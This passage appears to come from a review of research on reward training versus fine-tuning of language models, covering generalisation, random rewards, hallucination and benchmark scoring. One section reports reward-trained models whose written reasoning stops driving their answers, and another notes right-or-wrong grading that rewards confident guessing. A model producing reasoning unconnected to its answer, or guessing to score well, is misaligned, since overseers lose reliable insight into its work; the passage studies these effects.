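*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which solution methods a model had seen. The problems used arithmetic modulo 11, with the names of the numbers scrambled. In some, the model was given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The model first saw worked solutions to problems with two to five steps. These solutions went forwards through the operations, backwards from the end, or in a direction chosen at random. The table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine steps.

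| Methods in the worked solutions | Before reward | After reward on 2–5 steps | After reward on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods quickly learned which one suited each type of problem, and this accounted for most of its improvement. The models that had seen only one method never learned the other, but reward could still improve the method they had. On problems that asked for the starting number, the backwards-only model's score rose from 38.9% to 96.0%, but only when the reward training used longer problems than those in the examples.

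The same researchers then linked several problems so that the model needed each answer to solve the next. If the worked solutions included problems with two parts, reward extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reward produced no improvement, although the model could solve the parts separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

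### A condition that fits most of the results

The experiments differ in what the models could do before reward and in which problems earned it.

| Experiment | Before reward | Problems that earned reward | Result on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Single functions | Failed |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Combined functions | Learned |
| Cheng and colleagues | Chains of facts from each source | Chains across both sources | Learned |
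| Park and colleagues | General training | Puzzles with other patterns | Learned |
| Sun and colleagues | General training | Separate skills | Little gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single problems | Three to five parts | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single and two-part problems | Three to five parts | Learned |
| Wang and colleagues | General training | Single operations | Improved |

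In most cases, models learned to combine skills if they were rewarded for solving combined problems and could already solve some of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that rewarding single skills might not be enough for combined tasks. It also found that rewarding combined tasks improved the single skills.

The second part would explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model needed two-part examples. Their reward training used 1,024 problems, with eight attempts at each. In one pass, a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would receive about 80 rewards, but a model that succeeds once in a million would probably receive none. If the model almost never solved a three-part problem, there were almost no correct answers for reward to strengthen, and the two-part examples may have provided the first ones. Cheng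 and colleagues' model didn't have this difficulty because it answered between 24% and 35% of combined questions correctly before any reward, probably helped by having learned chains of up to five facts within each source.

Wang and colleagues' result is an exception because their models improved on longer problems without earning any reward on them. The longer problems required the model to apply another operation to the previous result. A model that can evaluate an ordinary expression step by step may already know how to do this. If so, it failed on longer problems only because it carried out the steps unreliably.

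This account also suggests how repeated selection could produce a new ability. A 20-step problem that the model solves once in a million attempts is useless for reward training at first. But training on shorter problems can make each step more reliable, until the model sometimes solves the longer problem and earns reward for that too. Each update strengthens only answers that the model can already produce, but after many updates it may solve problems that the base model almost never would.

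This kind of progress is not guaranteed. Sun and colleagues sorted problems about greatest common divisors into levels of difficulty and trained a model on the first four. Its accuracy on the fifth stayed at 3%.

### Multiplication after text prediction

If reward needs some initial successes, they have to come from earlier training. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small networks from scratch to multiply. Some examples showed the steps of long multiplication before the answer, and the rest gave only the answer. With steps in a quarter of the examples, the networks got almost no products of five-digit numbers right when they always chose the most likely next token. After the researchers switched to rewarding correct answers, accuracy rose rapidly to about 100%.

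Sampling suggests that the networks already had this ability before they were rewarded for correct answers, even though it appears to be new. In some runs, networks that had seen the steps in a quarter of their examples began to get about a quarter of their sampled answers right. They wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and were right when they did. Otherwise they guessed and were almost never right. Such a network would get at least one of 16 attempts right about 99% of the time. Its most likely response was a guess without the steps, so a test that checked only that response missed what the network had learned.

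Tsilivis and colleagues explain the effect of reward with a simpler task, in which the network must decide whether a list of +1s and −1s multiplies to +1 or −1. A bare guess is right half the time, and an answer with all the steps is always right. Suppose a share p of the answers includes the steps. If training keeps only the correct answers and the network learns to match them, the new share is

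p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

A share of 1% grows to 2.0% after one round, 24.4% after five and 39.3% after six. Once the share passes one third, the network writes out the steps even when it always chooses the likeliest token. The researchers prove this for a simple linear model and found about the same threshold in experiments with transformers.

Reward helped only when the networks had already learned something from prediction. In the hardest case, with seven-digit numbers and the steps shown in only 10% of the examples, none of three networks learned from the worked examples, and reward training then failed too. When every example included the steps, the networks quickly learned to multiply by prediction alone, so they didn't need a contrastive signal to learn the procedure. Reward made them use it reliably when most examples left out the steps.

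A pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters behaved similarly at first. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned it on GSM8K solutions, only 5% of which included the reasoning. Training with reward then quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on solutions that all included the reasoning. Its accuracy kept rising after that, and its solutions came to differ from the fine-tuning examples. They think the model was probably drawing on its original pretraining by then.

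### Procedures that the text did not demonstrate

In the multiplication experiment, the training text contained the full method. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested whether reward could also produce methods that the text did not contain. They pretrained a network on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded only correct final answers. The network first became more reliable at the basic rules, then began to merge several rewrites into one valid step. For example, if one rule turns "ab" into "c" and another turns "cd" into "e", a merged step would turn "abd" directly into "e".

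With these merged steps, the network solved new problems that its pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. When the researchers instead continued next-token training on the network's own correct answers, the network improved at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. The new procedures emerged only if the network had learned during pretraining to organise the basic rules into procedures for simplifying a string.

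Qwen3-4B, a general language model, gave a similar result when simplifying logic circuits. After reward training, it found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. This is hard to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' view of the base model as an upper limit, at least for the numbers of attempts they considered. It still fits the idea that reward begins with rare successes, because the model occasionally found such solutions before training.

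When an AI system proves an open conjecture, it can't have copied the proof from its training text. But the proof doesn't show how much reward contributed, because the system may combine text prediction, later training and extended search. To measure that, researchers would have to give a base model the same tools and amount of search.

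## Does training on right and wrong answers teach rules or shortcuts?

A model that solves more problems after reward training may have learned a rule or only a shortcut. Researchers can tell which by changing the task after training. They usually compare the model with one trained by supervised fine-tuning, which uses only good answers.

### Changing the rules of a game

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used two tasks whose rules they changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. With the cards J, 6, 4 and 4, the training rule allows 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24. Under the test rule that sum is 25, and a correct answer is (11 − 6) × 4 + 4. In the other task,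 the model followed written directions through city streets. It learned to give its moves as compass directions, but in the test had to give them as "left" and "right".

The table shows performance under the new rules, as the percentage of card games won or of single moves that were correct.

| Task | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
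| Card game, cards shown in a picture | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, streets shown in pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

In all four cases, reward training improved performance and fine-tuning reduced it. But the gains in the card game were small, and the reward-trained model still lost about 85% of games under the new rule. Most of the difference between the two methods came from fine-tuning making the model worse. The results are therefore better evidence that reward training preserves a model's ability to follow changed instructions than that it teaches arithmetic. Reward training also didn't replace fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues used first to make the model's output format stable.

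### New combinations and internal features

Another test is whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) uses four benchmarks, including one in which a model translates commands into actions. The model might learn from "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", and then have to translate "jump twice and turn left". Rewarding exact matches after some fine-tuning gave better results than fine-tuning alone on every benchmark, by 0.3 to 6.6 percentage points. The largest gain was on commands that needed longer outputs than any in training, where a Llama model went from 11.9% to 18.5%.

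On two of the other benchmarks, a model turns questions into database queries. The fine-tuned models' errors on these contained more three-token sequences that were common in the training outputs. This is direct evidence that the models relied on a surface regularity, filling in familiar fragments where the question required something else. Reward training made this less frequent, but most of its advantage disappeared when the models had several attempts. With ten attempts at the longer commands, both kinds of training reached 23.8%. As in much of the dispute over pass@k, reward training mainly made the model more likely to choose answers it could already produce.

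Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the cause inside the models. They trained one copy of each base model by fine-tuning and another by reward, using the same mathematics problems, and tested both on other subjects. On a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 78.5% before training, 89.5% after reward training and 51.8% after fine-tuning. On common-sense questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after reward training and 30.1% after fine-tuning. Here too, much of the advantage of reward training came from preserving what the model could already do.

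To compare the copies, Shi and colleagues described their activations with a shared set of features. Fine-tuning quickly produced many features that the base model lacked, while reward training made fewer and smaller changes. The researchers then took questions that the reward-trained model got right and the base model got wrong, and looked for features that were more active in the reward-trained model. They found 50 features common to five subjects in one model and 16 in the other. Switching these off in the reward-trained models made 14% to 46% of the correct answers wrong, depending on the model and subject. Strengthening them in the base models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

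Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models had the necessary knowledge but didn't normally use it. The size of these effects is hard to interpret because, on the chosen questions, the reward-trained model started with every answer right and the base model with every answer wrong, so the first score could only fall and the second could only rise. But the features had similar effects on two other tests that the researchers had not used to find them.

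### Learning from a single sum

In *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards on just one problem, the sum 6454502 + 1214210 in base 7. Base 7 uses only the digits 0 to 6, so 5 + 2 is written 10. Before training, the model couldn't add seven-digit numbers in base 7. After each batch of attempts, training made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that had reached the correct answer, 11002012.

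The researchers tested the model on 128 other seven-digit sums in base 7. Its accuracy peaked at about 7%, or roughly nine sums, around the time it learned to solve the training problem. With further training, it still solved that problem every time but got worse at the others. This is consistent with the model memorising the answer, since a reward based only on the final number is the same whether the model recalls 11002012 or calculates it.

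Even the peak doesn't show that the model discovered the rule from one example, because the prompt explained how to add digit by digit from the right, writing down the remainder after division by 7 and carrying the rest. Reward seems to have made the model follow these instructions more reliably. If errors at the seven digits were independent, 7% accuracy would mean getting each digit right about 68% of the time. Cai and colleagues report that careful further training near the peak improved the result.

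They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model in stages on a type of sum from quantum field theory. After they rewarded it on problems from the three simplest levels, its accuracy on the next level rose from 0.9% to 9.5%. This is better evidence that the model learned a procedure it could transfer to harder problems, although the prompt again described the main steps.

### Why fine-tuned models ignored the new rules

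*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, October 2025) reproduced the failure of fine-tuning on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, and found a simple reason for it. In Sokoban, the model learned to move with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, the prompt gave these commands new names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

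The fine-tuned Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the old commands and none with the new ones. When Lin and colleagues gave it the new instructions but scored its moves as if the old commands still applied, it solved 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but ignored the part of the prompt that named the commands. That part had been identical in every training example, so using it had never improved a prediction.

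To fix this, the researchers varied the prompt by replacing the four commands in each training example with random words and stating what each word meant. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the Qwen model solved after each kind of training. The score for new commands is an average over three sets of names, and the harder puzzles have a larger grid and a second box.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | New commands | Harder puzzles | New instructions, old commands accepted |
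|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 9 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning | 100 | 58 | 28 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 0 |
| Brief fine-tuning, then reward | 90 | 67 | 10 | 0 |

Varying the prompts solved the problem of new commands without any negative examples. It did not help with harder puzzles, but written reasoning did. With both varied prompts and written reasoning, the fine-tuned model did better than the reward-trained one on every test in the table. The card game gave similar results, except that a reward-trained Llama model did better, at 37% against 23%, when the game used five cards instead of four.

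The reward training in this comparison may have been weak. In Sokoban, it rewarded moves that matched an expert's, which leaves little room to discover other solutions, and the Llama model reached only 43% even on familiar puzzles. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can produce models that adapt to new instructions, but it is less convincing evidence that fine-tuning is better than reward training.

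### Four possible causes of the advantage

Besides penalising wrong answers, reward training differs from ordinary fine-tuning in other ways. It trains the model on its own answers, usually generates many answers to each problem, and often lets the model write out its reasoning. Any of these differences could help the model adapt to new tasks.

Chu and colleagues fine-tuned without long written reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions that a checker had confirmed as correct, then tested the models on other subjects. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. When the researchers cut the training solutions to a short worked summary and the answer, the scores were 40.3% and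 48.3%. Training only on reasoning about the arithmetic puzzle Countdown gave 43.8% and 53.0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models learn procedures they can use in other subjects, such as checking a result or going back after a dead end.

The length of training also mattered. After one pass through the examples, the model was better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere and got worse at some tasks. During longer training, scores on other subjects typically fell at first and then rose above their starting level, so stopping early would have suggested that fine-tuning doesn't transfer. Smaller models gained much less, and some produced longer answers without becoming more accurate. Fine-tuning on reasoning also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cites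 several other studies in which models did much worse or transferred poorly without written reasoning.

Reward training typically samples eight answers to each problem, while a fine-tuning set typically contains one. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two methods using equal amounts of data. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve kinds of reasoning outside mathematics. Reward training raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did worse, but it came close to reward training when it used the same number of correct answers, about 39,000. Fine-tuning did as well as reward training or better when the researchers also added about 98,000 answers that ended in a wrong result, to match the total number used in reward training.

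Hou and colleagues also used a language model to label the methods in the solutions and found 138, most of them rare. Larger samples of answers to the same problem included more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on the new tasks. But having more examples is not enough if the model sees each one too few times. Ren and colleagues compared training on 20,000 examples seen once with training on 2,500 examples seen eight times, for the same number of updates. On the science questions, models trained on the smaller set scored 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for the larger set.

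A model that trains on its own answers, known as on-policy samples, has less to change than one that imitates somebody else's. This could explain why reward training does less damage to other abilities. Hou and colleagues found that fine-tuning on answers from a reward-trained copy of the same model transferred better than fine-tuning on a larger model's answers. A mixture was better still. With the full number of answers, the best mixture took 90% from the reward-trained copy and 10% from the larger model, and it beat reward training itself. The copy's answers were not strictly on-policy, because the researchers collected them in advance from a finished model. Similarity to the model's own writing therefore seems to matter, but the model may not need fresh samples after every update.

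Lin and colleagues tested a related idea by adding a penalty during fine-tuning for moving the model too far from its starting point. The penalty helped the model follow new instructions, but less than varying the prompts did. Staying close to the original model is probably part of the explanation.

Hou and colleagues' experiment included 98,000 wrong answers that weren't marked as wrong. The model imitated them just as it imitated the correct ones, and its performance on new tasks improved. This may be because a solution with a wrong result can still contain many correct steps. Ren and colleagues found that low-quality solutions hurt performance, but those solutions came from a different dataset without long reasoning, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Penalizing wrong answers may still help, as Mu and colleagues found when they trained models on wrong answers alone and tested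 them on unfamiliar problems. But a model doesn't need penalties at this stage to do as well on new tasks as a reward-trained model.

Contrast may still be needed to produce the examples that a model imitates. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model they had first trained by reward on each task, and kept only solutions with correct answers. Hou and colleagues' best data came mostly from a reward-trained model. Ren and colleagues discarded wrong solutions, and got similar results when they switched their source of solutions to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reward. These experiments show that a model can learn adaptable methods by imitating good examples from another model, but they don't test whether anyone could have produced such examples without a contrastive signal.

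### Logic problems labelled true or false

The strongest evidence that training on labeled answers doesn't guarantee that a model learns the rules comes from an experiment with plentiful, perfectly accurate labels. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained the language model BERT to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. Suppose Alice is kind and tall, anyone kind is happy, and anyone happy and tall is famous. It follows in two steps that Alice is famous. Each problem's label was true if the statement could be proved and false if it could not.

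BERT could in principle have learned the correct procedure. Zhang and colleagues proved this by setting its weights by hand to carry out that procedure. The first layer reads the problem, and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions already hold. This twelve-layer version solved all problems of up to ten steps.

The researchers generated training problems in two ways. In the "rules first" method, they chose facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements were true. In the "labels first" method, they decided which statements would be true and then chose facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce every problem of the permitted size, and both follow the same rules of logic. Yet a model trained on problems from one method often failed on problems from the other. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent by the number of steps a problem required.

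| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

In the last row, the model did little better than guessing on problems of only two steps. A procedure that works for short proofs and fails on long ones therefore can't explain that result, though it might explain the second row. A model trained on both kinds of problem scored near-perfectly on both, but its accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the labels-first method.

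### Why the shortcuts can't all be removed

The number of rules in a problem helps predict the answer. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable, but never the reverse, so statements tend to be true more often in problems with more rules. Among the rules-first problems, the statement was true in 49.9% of those with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. A model that answered "true" whenever there were many rules would often be right without applying any of them.

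To stop the number of rules in a problem from hinting at its answer, the researchers discarded problems until true and false were equally common for each number of rules, up to 80. A model trained on the balanced problems got 68.1% of the six-step labels-first problems right, compared with 57.3% for the original model. The original model also did worse on the balanced problems than on the unbalanced ones, which confirms that it had been using the number of rules.

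Balancing is expensive. If a share p of the problems with some feature are true, and p is above one half, then only as many true problems can stay as there are false ones. The share that remains is 2(1 − p). To end up with as many problems as before, one has to generate

1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. For problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of which are true, the factor is between 5 and 6. If the rules also have a certain average number of conditions, 97.5% are true and the factor is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are true and the factor is about 56. Each additional feature makes the answer more predictable and the balancing more costly, and the features can combine in more ways than anyone could list.

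Shortcuts come from logic itself and appear even in carefully collected data. Whether a statement follows depends on the facts and rules, so many simple measurements of those facts and rules will partly predict the answer. Labelling the false cases doesn't remove these shortcuts, because they can predict the label "false" as well as the label "true".

This is a practical obstacle, but it doesn't prove that no network can learn the rule. BERT is small by current standards and had to produce its answer in one pass, without generating intermediate steps. Training rewarded only the final judgement. The small network that learned modular addition was trained on a large share of all possible sums, whereas no training set could cover a comparable share of these logic problems.

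### Rewards unrelated to the answer

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that rewarding a model at random, regardless of whether its answers are right, sometimes helps almost as much as rewarding it correctly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

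The result is surprising because the updates from random rewards cancel out on average. If a coin toss decides each reward, every answer has the same average reward, so the average update pⱼ(rⱼ − r̄) is zero for all of them. Any systematic improvement must come from something else in the training.

One possible cause is clipping, a safeguard that limits how much a batch of updates can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08. Clipping can therefore block decreases in that token's probability but not increases, whereas it can block both for a token with a probability of 0.01. As a result, random updates tend to make likely tokens even likelier. According to Shao and colleagues, this strengthened Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened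 to work well on these problems.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the experiment on newly generated calculations. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved performance, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

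Memorised problems may not fully explain the effect of random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards using training data that did not appear among the model's listed sources. It attributes their effect mainly to changes in how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. Another study, described in *Checking the Checkers*, found gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the bias from clipping was too small to matter. It attributes the gains to the model's initial strength.

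In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave an OLMo-2 model random rewards for its responses to meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome depended heavily on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The researchers suggest that the instruction draws out useful behaviour the model already has, and that some random updates happen to strengthen it.

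The cause remains disputed, but the experiments show that an improvement after reward training is weak evidence that the model learned from the difference between right and wrong answers, unless random rewards fail to produce the same improvement. Problems written after the model's training data was collected provide a better test. The collapse under inverted rewards shows that correctness matters when the model can't rely on familiar problems.

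### Whether the written reasoning affects the answer

A reward-trained model often writes out steps that look like a rule. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer depends on these steps. They cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the probability is the same at every point, the answer was effectively fixed before the reasoning began, and the measure of causal importance is 0.

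Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and operations on tables of numbers. The reasoning became less important to the model's answers on 19 tasks, and on 18 its importance was close to zero by the end. The researchers also asked a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On 17 tasks, the reasoning was less often enough for this as training went on, even though training generally improved the first model's accuracy.

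As a further check, the researchers trained other copies of the model to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, these copies did about as well, averaging 5 percentage points higher in accuracy. On the other tasks, the copies that could write out their reasoning were 18 percentage points more accurate. The written steps therefore improved accuracy on some tasks but helped almost not at all on others. In one example, a model became better at transforming a table of numbers while its explanation shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate tables.

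The model might have carried out a correct procedure internally, as the network for modular addition did, and written the explanation separately, so low importance doesn't by itself show that it used a shortcut. Low importance does make sensible-looking steps poor evidence for either view, since the reward depends only on the final answer.

The researchers found two remedies. On eight tasks where the reasoning had little effect on the answer, they fine-tuned the model on as few as 64 explanations from a stronger model before reward training. This raised causal importance after reward training to about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the explanations, and accuracy was higher too. Adding a separate reward for causal importance also made the answer depend more on the reasoning, but left accuracy about the same.

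### Consistency in current models

A model that applies a rule should give the right answer every time, even when the names or the order of the clauses change. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 groups of four closely related questions, all meant to be easy for people. The questions cover skills such as counting objects, following a sequence of moves and editing a string of letters. To pass a group under the strictest measure, a model has to answer all four questions correctly four times each.

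The best five models gave correct answers 96% to 98% of the time, but under the strict measure they passed 85.8% of groups on average. The weakest of the 18 models passed far fewer. Each of the best five got at least one answer right in every group, so none entirely lacked the required ability.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right in only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of groups. The actual figure was 85.8%, so the errors were concentrated in particular questions. This fits a procedure that fails on certain inputs better than one that occasionally fails on any input.

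The benchmark probably exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People weren't perfectly consistent either. Four people attempted the original question in each of the 136 groups, and all four were right in 86 of them.

Most of the errors also don't show that a model lacked a rule. Visual perception problems accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph may still subtract correctly. The 228 text-only questions are a better test of whether a model applies rules consistently, because it doesn't have to interpret a picture first.

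## Can contrast between true and false outputs teach facts about the world?

A model that has learned to add can work out a sum it has never seen, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday, because nothing else it has learned determines the date. The training signal has to supply the date, and training signals differ greatly in how much information they carry.

### The information in a sentence and in a verdict

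One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all 365 dates are equally likely, a sentence that states somebody's birthday carries log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Now suppose the model guesses a date and a checker replies only "right" or "wrong". The reply "right" would also carry 8.5 bits, but it comes once in 365 guesses. The reply "wrong" rules out a single date and carries about 0.004 bits. The average is

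(1/365) × 8.51 + (364/365) × 0.004 ≈ 0.03 bits

One sentence therefore carries about as much information as 300 verdicts on blind guesses. Reward training would make poor use of even the little information in those verdicts. If the model samples eight dates, there is a 98% chance that all of them are wrong. All eight then earn the same reward, so subtracting the mean reward leaves no update. The checker must also already have the birthday, so developers could have put it in the training text instead.

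A verdict provides more information when the model has partly learned the fact. If the model has narrowed a person's birthday down to two equally likely dates, a verdict on either one provides a full bit, which is enough to identify the correct date. Reward is therefore better suited to strengthening facts that a model half knows than to supplying new ones. Reward also affects whether the model answers at all. A verdict on one sum may improve a procedure that the model uses for many others, but a verdict on one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's.

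### Why fitting the text produces false facts

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a language model produces. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that such errors would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes.

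Their proof relates producing statements to judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all E plausible errors. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge, which accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/E. If there are V valid statements, then

rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − V/E − δ

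Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the text.

If the judge accepts an error, the model produces that error with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2E) share of the test. This gives the factor of two. If the judge rejects valid statements, a calibrated model still has to give rejected statements as much total probability as the text does. Each rejected statement has a probability of 1/E or less, so valid ones can take up at most V/E of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

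Suppose a model has never read a certain person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is below that, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. It misjudges half of the test, and δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

The model never trains on the labels in this imaginary test, but the argument also shows why contrast alone wouldn't help. Labelled true and false birthdays of other people would give the judge no information about this person's birthday.

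A corpus repeats some birthdays, such as Einstein's, and gives others only once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthday facts. This follows from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the observations are of things seen only once, the next observation has about a one-in-five chance of being something new. The exact theorem subtracts corrections, which reduce the bound from 20% to about 19% for a perfectly calibrated model and a billion training examples. Unlike the impossibility results for Gold's game, this theorem gives a minimum error rate after a finite amount of text.

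Reasoning can correct errors about rules, though it could not have produced Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, answering 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

"False" has a narrow meaning in some of this theory. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as anything that belongs to the distribution of documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks.

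### Whether such errors are inevitable

The bound applies to models that stay calibrated, which prediction training encourages. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid errors by saying "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise concludes that hallucinations are avoidable, although no model will answer every question correctly because some questions can't be answered.

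Xu and colleagues (2024) prove a more pessimistic theorem, that for some possible sets of right answers, any language model will be wrong on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that these inputs may hardly ever occur. For example, if only one question in a billion is longer than a certain length, a model could get all of the infinitely many longer questions wrong and still have an error rate of one in a billion. They prove that enough good training data can bring the probability of error arbitrarily close to zero, given some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be.

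This is a better reply to Xu and colleagues than to Kalai and colleagues. For birthdays, "enough good data" means text that includes nearly all the birthdays people will ask about. If a corpus mentions many people only once, it probably leaves out many others, and the model can avoid errors about their birthdays only by declining to answer.

### When declining to answer pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers persist after later training because of how developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A blind guess at someone's birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while answering "I don't know" scores 0.

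They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if c is above t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
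|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 | +0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and decline if it is 9. Telling the model the confidence threshold lets it do well under either rule. The calculation shows that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing, but it doesn't show how much of current models' guessing comes from developers' efforts to score well on benchmarks.

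### Schulman and Goldberg on imitation

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that the way developers fine-tune models can teach them to guess. According to The Decoder, he described a base model as containing a kind of graph of facts, which fine-tuning teaches the model to use. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, training on a question about it teaches the model to report what it has stored. But if the graph lacks the title of the film about Han Solo, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to guess. And if the graph contains the answer, training the model to respond "I don't know" can teach it to withhold facts it has stored.

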